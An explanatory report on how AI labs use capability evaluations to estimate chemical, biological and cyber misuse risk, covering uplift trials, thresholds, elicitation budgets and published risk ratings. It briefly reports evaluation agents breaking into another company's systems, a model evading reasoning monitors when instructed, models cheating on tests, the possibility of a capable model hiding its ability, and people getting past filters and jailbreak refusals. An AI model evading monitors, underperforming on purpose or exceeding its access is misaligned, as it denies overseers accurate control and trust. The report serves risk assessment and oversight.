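# Inferring real-world misuse risk from capability evaluations run inside AI labs

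## What do AI labs test for, and what is inferred from the results?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests on their most capable models before release, partly to look for skills that could help someone cause large-scale harm. Two main concerns are chemical and biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. Nearly all of AI companies' published safety frameworks cover both, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring, account checks and access limits meant to prevent people from misusing a model's abilities.

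A model's capabilities are distinct from its tendencies and from how people use it. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat dangerous capability as a potential for harm, because whether harm follows also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filtering of its output. Companies nevertheless use test results to judge how dangerous a model is in the world. They publish those judgements in the system cards that accompany new models, and sometimes in periodic risk reports.

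### The main kinds of evaluation

The simplest test is a question set, also known as a benchmark. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about practical laboratory problems. Every model faces the same questions, so evaluators can compare models easily. But *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that a model may have seen the answers during training, or may exploit unintended patterns in the wording, such as the correct option always being the longest.

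An agent task gives the model tools and a goal. In a typical cyber task, the model gets a command line and a small program with a hidden flaw, and it succeeds if it retrieves a secret string that can be reached only by exploiting the flaw. Biology tasks tend to be long planning exercises. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs virology tasks in which an agent has to design a complex process from start to finish.

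In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and probe the model freely. For Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate them. One scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). A separate 0-to-3 scale rates how feasible the plan looks. Both ratings are opinions about a plan that nobody carries out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that red-teaming exercises usually stop once harmful content appears, and rarely check what the same people could have managed with ordinary tools.

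Trials with human participants compare how people perform with and without a model. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a biology study in which one group has a frontier model, another has only web search, and both attempt specific steps of a laboratory protocol. Participants in some trials produce written work, while in others they work at a laboratory bench. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding an arm in which the model works alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the participants worked productively with the model or merely passed on its answer.

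A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a complete attack. The model might start with an ordinary employee's access to one machine and have to reach a protected database elsewhere on the network, while evaluators record how far it gets. Unlike an agent task, which can isolate a single skill, a range requires the model to combine many skills in the right order and recover from its own mistakes.

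### Why labs test with safeguards off

Released models refuse many dangerous requests, and in a capability test a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge because both score zero. Companies therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. Anthropic gives this reason for using one in its red-teaming, its human trials and some of its automated biology tests. However, even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses.

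A company also needs to know what its model can do without safeguards before it can decide how strong those safeguards need to be. Safeguards can fail. Users find prompts that get past refusals (jailbreaks), and a thief who stole the model could remove its protections. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. In that case, as Zhang stresses, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model.

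Apart from refusals, a score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's ability. A stress test tries to draw out the most a model can do by providing strong tools and a large budget and removing safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a maximal capability evaluation. It advises evaluators to keep a particular adversary in mind, such as someone who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, and not to assume unlimited resources. Otherwise, the results can reflect resources that no real attacker has.

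### Uplift, threat models and proxy tasks

Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with the best alternative, such as an internet search. The comparison matters because a model can produce alarming text that is also available in any library. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students used chatbots to look for information about pandemic pathogens, and the write-up drew wide attention from policymakers. The exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so, as Goldstein and Sastry observe, it could not show what the chatbots had added.

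Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance with the model) ÷ (performance without it)

If 10 in 100 people complete a task unaided and 30 in 100 complete it with the model, the ratio U is 3. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. If some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new task possible. A small trial can produce this result by chance, since it takes only one success with the model and none without it.

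Uplift has to be measured for a particular kind of actor. A threat model describes who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI model could help them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares harm to a gate and an actor's resources, such as money, materials, expertise and staff, to the rungs of a ladder. The actor may already have some of these resources, and AI can add some of the missing ones. An AI model that explains a laboratory technique may add little for an expert, and may still leave a novice far from able to cause harm.

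Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known weapon. The other concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new one and would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Other companies are less specific. Zhang compared the published frameworks of twelve developers and found undefined labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". One exception is Magic, a small AI developer, whose cyber policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. An evaluator can build a test around that description, but with "low-skilled" they have to choose the participants, time and budget themselves, and each choice can change the result.

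No responsible laboratory would ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so evaluators use a proxy task, a safer task that they think needs similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking a proxy by measuring how well results on it predict results on similar tasks. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example threshold, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the other task's results. This is a modest threshold, and evaluators must still judge whether results on harmless tasks carry over to the dangerous one.

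### The chain from a score to harm

Seven links connect a test result with harm in the world.

1. The score. Evaluators observe it directly, for one version of a model under one set of conditions.
2. The model's ability. Evaluators infer this from the score. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, and leaked answers make it look more able.
3. The help it gives a particular actor. A human trial observes this for its own participants on its own tasks. Question sets, agent tasks and cyber ranges involve no such person, so anyone who reads uplift from them has to assume how a user would put the ability to work.
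4. That actor's chance of success. Here assumption takes over almost entirely. A real attempt also needs materials, money, time and secrecy, and it can fail at a step that no test included. A cyber range comes closest to observing a whole attempt, though on a network that its designers built.
5. The number of actors who try. No capability test bears on this. Estimates come from intelligence work, criminal records and the history of terrorism.
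6. The harm done if an attempt succeeds. This too comes from outside the test, for instance from past epidemics or the costs of past cyberattacks.
7. The reduction from safeguards. A helpful-only test leaves them out by design, so the company has to measure them separately and then put them back into the estimate. The UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has described an "uplift model" for this purpose, which combines tests of safeguards with capability evaluations and threat models.

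Links four to six fit into a simple product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success

The AI model's contribution is the difference between this product in a world with the model and in a world without it. Numerical risk models are attempts to quantify each factor.

An uplift ratio alone does not measure risk, because the added risk also depends on how likely an attempt was to succeed without the model. Suppose a model makes success five times as likely. If the chance without it was 1 in 100, the model adds 4 in 100. If the chance was 1 in a million, it adds 4 in a million, which is 10,000 times less. Even these figures may be too high, because a fivefold gain on a test task may not carry over to a whole attempt. The ratio can also understate the risk, because a model that makes an attack look easier may lead more people to try, and a trial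 with recruited volunteers cannot detect that.

A filter that blocks a misuser takes away the model's help, but the person keeps whatever chance of success older tools gave them. Even perfect safeguards on one model would therefore reduce the risk only to what it was before the model was available.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

In a paper by Goldstein and Sastry, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts the evidence on misuse into three stages, which are plausibility (whether a system can do a harmful thing at all), performance (how well it does it), and observed use (whether people use it that way). The scheme covers the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other research.

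Evaluators usually test whether a misuse is plausible by red-teaming, and one success can be enough to show that it is. Goldstein and Sastry would also let evaluators treat the misuse as plausible if a model falls just short and further training could make it succeed, though how close the model must come is a matter of judgement. A negative finding is harder to trust, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have produced a different result.

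Performance covers reliability, cost, ease of use and advantage over other tools. Evidence about it comes from benchmarks, experiments and estimates of what an operation would cost with and without the model. Few criminals will use a model that is expensive and unreliable and writes malicious software no better than what they already have, even if a red team has clearly shown that it can write such software.

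Evidence of observed use comes from company monitoring, journalists, outside investigators and incident databases. It can show that the assumptions behind a test were wrong. For example, evaluators might worry that terrorists will ask a model for a new chemical weapon, then find that terrorists use it to plan timing and logistics. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. Records of use are also incomplete because misusers try to stay hidden, and those who get caught may not resemble the rest.

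Tests that a lab runs before releasing a model can address plausibility and performance. Evaluators cannot assess observed use until the model has users, unless they rely on records of how people used earlier, less capable models.

### Marginal and absolute risk

A company deciding whether to release a model also has to compare it with other developers' models. Marginal risk is the risk that one company's models add to what already exists. Absolute risk is the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change little, because a misuser would switch to one of the other two. Each company's marginal risk is therefore small, even though the absolute risk may be very large.

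Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to acknowledging significant absolute risks even when its own contribution to them is limited. The meaning of "absolute risk" depends on context, because the policy also uses "remaining absolute risk" for the risk that remains from a threat after the company's own protective measures. The company's risk reports are meant to address overall as well as marginal risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

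The choice of baseline affects uplift trials too. If the control group may use last year's chatbot as well as a search engine, the measured uplift will probably shrink, even though people outside the trial are no less capable than before. If each new model is compared with the previous one in this way, each measured uplift can look small while the total grows. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy offers a fixed baseline, which is what a team could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023.

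## How does a test result become a risk rating?

Test scores are one part of a longer argument presented to a company's decision-makers. At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reads both and assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The panel then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

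At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They usually inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterwards, but the board and the trust must approve the report when marginal risk is a major part of the argument for going ahead.

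Each company judges both whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and how much risk remains once the required safeguards are working. A model can therefore cross a high threshold and still get a low risk rating.

### The thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of risk. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, quotes the definitions of High. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for each of its two threat models. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones.

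| Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, complete the whole engineering process without people |
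| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
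| Anthropic CB-2 | Substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need in order to develop and deploy new weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |

None of these definitions contains a test score, so evaluators have to decide how much help is "meaningful" and how many systems are "many". Anthropic once named the evaluations for each threshold in advance, but dropped that approach in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or prove too cautious. Its staff now have to argue from all the evidence. The policy gives some guidance on CB-2. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the scarce experts might number in the hundreds worldwide.

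Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark points at which a model could, without mitigations, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Because this definition refers to harm, evaluators need a threat model before they can apply it. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber refers only to what the model can do, so evaluators can apply it without deciding who would attack or how much damage would follow.

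Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says a separate compliance framework covers them. As a result, the company's August 2026 risk report gives no rating for cyber misuse. A security blogger criticises this gap in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026). Anthropic has still restricted its strongest models because of their cyber abilities. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights, but Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, while Fable 5 is on general release with broader filters. When the filters detect cyber work, they pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

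### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Under the "cannot rule out" rule, companies apply stronger safeguards as soon as they can no longer show that a model falls below a threshold, even without proof that it has crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3, its stronger set of protections against misuse and theft. It could still rule out that need for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. In an uplift trial, people using Opus 4 had scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8.

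The argument for the rule is that leaving a dangerous model unprotected can do far more harm than protecting a harmless one. Unnecessary filters block some users' requests until the company relaxes them, but the damage from a dangerous model left unprotected while tests continue may be impossible to undo. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. If a model raised the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be about $1.4 billion a year, not counting deaths.

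The objection is that a "cannot rule out" finding is weak evidence of actual danger. A company may reach that conclusion because its model came close to building a weapon in tests, or because its tests have become too easy to separate a harmless model from a dangerous one. Once models reach the top of a test, their scores can't distinguish a small improvement from a very large one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a problem of this kind in February with its threshold for automated AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would have liked. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that by August the company's most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in ability.

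The rule can also weaken the incentive to learn more about a model's risk. After Opus 4, Anthropic required ASL-3 for every model of similar or greater general ability, comparing models mainly by automated tests. In the February report, it reserved its expensive uplift trials for weaker models, whose safeguards were still undecided. This is sensible if the only aim is to choose safeguards, but it left the report without an uplift result for Opus 4.6, the most capable model it covered. The report used the Opus 4 result instead. Nine months after invoking the rule, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed.

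### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI went from uncertainty about its Astra model to a firm finding in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The night before, it had concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

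OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for more evidence. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every setting in which Astra acted as an agent, including training and evaluation. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

Some of the delays to Astra followed a separate security incident, so they are not evidence of what Astra could do. Agents that OpenAI was running on a cyber evaluation had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by halting some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

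On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first of the company's models at that level. By then, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" critical systems, so OpenAI also had to judge that these results would carry over to others. It based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole and did not publish a score that would have settled the question.

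In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The case for release therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection, including filters outside the model and stricter refusals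 for accounts it considers high-risk, so we cannot tell from the refusal rate alone how often a determined attacker would succeed.

OpenAI also had to guard against Astra taking harmful actions that no user had requested. It relied partly on monitoring the model's written reasoning, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI weighed this against other tests, in which Astra stayed within security limits more reliably than its predecessor.

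Astra's capability classification rose between August and September, but OpenAI still judged the remaining risk low enough to permit release. The "cannot rule out" decision looks justified in hindsight because further testing confirmed the concern, but testing never settled the question for Opus 4.

### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's February report, which assesses the company's activities as a whole, describes its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic believed this held for both marginal and absolute risk.

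The test results alone would not lead a reader to expect such a low rating. Opus 4.6 did better than human experts on all four parts of a biology benchmark, and it passed the level that Anthropic had set for concern on a long virology task. But Anthropic found it hard to tell from such scores how much Claude would help someone through a complex project lasting months. It gave three reasons:

- It does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are.
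- Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn theory into practice.
- Its tests rely on proxy tasks.

These uncertainties do not favour a low rating over a high one, because an attacker might be more skilled than Anthropic assumes, and tacit knowledge might matter less. The low rating depends on further assumptions about safeguards and how attackers would use the model.

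Anthropic argues that weaker models such as Sonnet 4 would add little risk even if attackers had full access to them. For Opus 4.6, it relies on filters that scan requests and answers as they are produced and block dangerous content. It also pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new way around the filters that works across many questions. If the filters failed, Anthropic would have to reconsider its risk rating for Opus 4.6, but not for Sonnet 4.

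Anthropic assumes that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions without making the answers worse. Under this assumption, a jailbreak that works only briefly matters less, because the attacker would soon lose that help. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and it is not confident either way. If short conversations are enough, the filters still offer some protection, but Anthropic is less confident in the result.

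Some customers can use the models without these filters. One life sciences company may have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users also have them, and a government version is open to people with US security clearances. Anthropic vets commercial customers itself and relies on the government's vetting for cleared users. Its protections against model theft are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. The February rating is therefore based on the assumptions that vetting works and that these insiders and attackers will not steal the models.

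### The eleven-month filter gap

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its next risk report and raised February's rating for known weapons from very low to low. It had discovered that in the February report it had overlooked a large group of people who had been using its models without biological filters.

Anthropic pays outside vendors for human feedback, which it uses to train its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off the bioweapon filters for all traffic from these vendors' workers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted the workers themselves, and many had no process that could stop even the relatively unskilled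 attackers described in CB-1. The setting also switched off the logging of suspicious requests, so no warnings reached a reviewer.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A few conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

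This is useful evidence against obvious misuse, but it depends on the search model recognising a dangerous conversation. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A search is therefore more likely to catch a careless novice than a trained biologist with a plausible cover story. Legitimate work can also look alarming. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

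Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning uses the February assumption that an attacker needs help over weeks or months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) thinks a single conversation could help substantially, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps. If he is right, short conversations are little reassurance.

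Anthropic concluded from the discovery that similar faults might exist without its knowledge. A second incident on the same platforms supports this. A few contractors had used a flaw to obtain an access key that gave them unfiltered use of Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

The two ratings for February cover the same models, and no test score changed between them. Anthropic changed its view of the safeguards and of who had been able to avoid them. In August it raised another rating, for the risk of its models acting harmfully on their own. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it was less certain after incidents in cyber evaluations. As thezvi points out, Anthropic has no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". A reader therefore cannot tell from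 a higher rating whether the company thinks the probability has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

### More capability, same rating

Anthropic's risk rating for new chemical and biological weapons stayed the same even as its models became more capable. In February, the company judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to a well-resourced team, and it rated the risk as low with substantial uncertainty. It later found that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help such a team. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 still fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The August rating was still low with substantial uncertainty, as rud.is notes.

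A risk rating can reasonably stay the same as models become more capable if safeguards improve too, and Anthropic's policy requires protections for a wider range of biology requests once a model reaches CB-2. But the rating also depends on estimates of what attackers will do. According to thezvi's account of the August report, Anthropic put the chance that a given actor would attempt such a weapon at 1% to 10%, and gave the same range for the chance that an attempt would succeed. It put the chance that someone would use a successfully made weapon, or release it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade.

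Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for one actor, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these results if there are about ten such actors. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and none of the three factors is a test score.

Mowshowitz finds several of the figures too low. He thinks a large state would be much more likely to try if it expected to succeed, and he considers the estimate for accidental release hard to reconcile with history. He also argues that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, so a finding of significant uplift should change the estimate unless better safeguards offset it. Even if Anthropic's figures are right, he regards a 2% chance per decade of a catastrophe worse than COVID-19 as a very serious risk.

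### Changing thresholds as models approach them

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 also depended on a definition the company had recently rewritten. Under the earlier wording, recorded in hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since 26 May 2026, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold.

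The new wording is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons that would do damage comparable to COVID-19, while the old definition covered only far more damaging ones. It is therefore uncertain whether Mythos 5 would have met the old definition, although the finding of significant help satisfies a large part of it. Anthropic said it changed the definition to track the threat of concern more closely. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic presented the revision as a clarification. Mowshowitz accepts that a model replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic will now overlook other ways a model could help.

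Anthropic has loosened or reworded its commitments before, usually saying that a rule had proved impractical. In 2024 it dropped a fixed safety margin between a model's tested ability and the threshold, because evaluators could not predict the right margin with confidence. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards at a certain level of autonomous ability, because it decided that level did not justify them. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated AI research again, after finding the idea hard to define.

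Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously promised to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises it will not follow in practice, but fears that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

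OpenAI has faced similar criticism. It downgraded or removed some areas of risk when it revised its framework in April 2025, and thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company's list of changes was incomplete.

Mowshowitz thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax a threshold. Evidence can show that a rule was too strict, and companies that could never loosen a rule would avoid writing strict ones. But a threshold is meant to commit a company before it has a finished model and a commercial reason to release it, so he wants much stronger grounds for any change made while a decision is pending. He no longer reads the thresholds literally. He expects companies to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous without having crossed it. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good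 decisions about which models to release.

OpenAI used the same definition of Critical on 7 August and 1 September, rather than changing it to avoid applying it to Astra. Its framework allows a company to release a Critical model if the safeguards are strong enough, so crossing the threshold delayed Astra without blocking it. Such a framework gives a company under commercial pressure less reason to change the threshold and more reason to judge its own safeguards generously.

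## What follows when a stress test finds more capability than expected?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a well-secured company network. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for models to find, and AISI expected it to defeat models for much longer than it did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, and that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

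A surprisingly high score has five common explanations, with different implications for the new model and for older ones already in use.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Implication for the new model | Implication for earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more able than forecast | It beats its predecessor under the same conditions on several unrelated tests | The risk estimate should rise | Their ratings can stand |
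| Earlier tests drew out too little | Older models also improve when retested with the new tools or budget | The risk estimate should rise, and ability may be higher still | They may be more dangerous than their ratings, and some are already public |
| The test leaked, or the model remembered answers from training | The score drops on fresh tasks written after training | The score is too high, and true ability is unknown | Their scores on the same test may be too high |
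| The model cheated | Transcripts show a forbidden shortcut | The score is weak evidence of the tested skill | Evaluators need to check old transcripts |
| The set-up was too easy | Weak models also succeed, or the score drops once evaluators fix a fault | Ability on the intended task is unknown | Scores from the same set-up may be too high |

An unexpectedly high score can reflect both a flaw in the test and a real gain in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the range was not trivially easy, although a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular, a company that runs its own cyber tests, had also reported a sharp increase over GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). A leak or a fault in one organisation's test cannot easily explain a similar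 jump in another's.

The gain was uneven, however. Irregular found almost no change in the ability to evade detection, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with better tools or a larger budget.

### Why a fair score is a lower bound

A score is fair if the model got it by using the skill the test is meant to measure. A fair score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because the model might score higher with a better prompt, an extra tool or further training.

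*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of a first test score that understated a model's capability. GPT-4 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Other researchers then gave it new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The same model then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, about 14 times as many, and all of them when allowed several attempts.

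Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything a model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalises this argument, proving that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, since a capable model can give exactly the answers a weaker one would.

A fair score is a lower bound on a model's ability at tasks like those in the test, but not on real-world harm. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a set correctly, evaluators can expect a similar result on other questions of the same kind. They cannot assume the same success rate in a real attack, which may be harder than the test or may allow approaches that the test ruled out.

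*Frontier Lag* (2026) treats any claim about a model's ability that doesn't say how the ability was elicited as applying only to the configuration tested. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that companies publish their results as lower bounds and state the prompts, tools and budgets they used. It considers thorough elicitation most important before a company publishes a model's weights. If someone later finds a better way to use a published model, every copy becomes more dangerous without any change to the model itself.

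### How much the computing budget matters

One easily measured part of elicitation is how much computing a model may use on each task. Evaluators limit this, usually by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A low limit saves money, and until recently it had little effect on scores because models soon got stuck.

AISI and Irregular reran some of their private cyber tasks with much larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models improved too, though by less.

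In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 5 million to 10 million, but uses 25 million extra tokens instead of 5 million. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

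Real attackers could afford these budgets, since AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators spend most of their money repeating many tasks many times, but an attacker may need only one success.

Larger token budgets help more in some fields than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition. On the 71-task cyber benchmark, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, meaning that their scores were rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

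By contrast, raising the token budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Nearly doubling the already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, added 0.3 percentage points.

AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running an exploit and seeing whether it succeeds. A model writing a plan for a biology experiment gets no such feedback, so the gains on cyber tasks are weak evidence that biology scores would rise too. McFadyen and colleagues did not test models on biological weapons.

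Tests with small token budgets also miss capability on the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that the tokens needed to solve a task rise with the time a skilled person would take. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI summarises ability on such tasks as a time horizon. Its 80% horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For the best models, raising only the token budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

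If a company rated a released model using a small budget, this result means the model may have been more dangerous than its rating from the start. The company can retest it and tighten the safeguards on any version it still controls. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so a budget that few attackers can afford when a model comes out may be affordable for many a year later.

### Remembered answers and cheating

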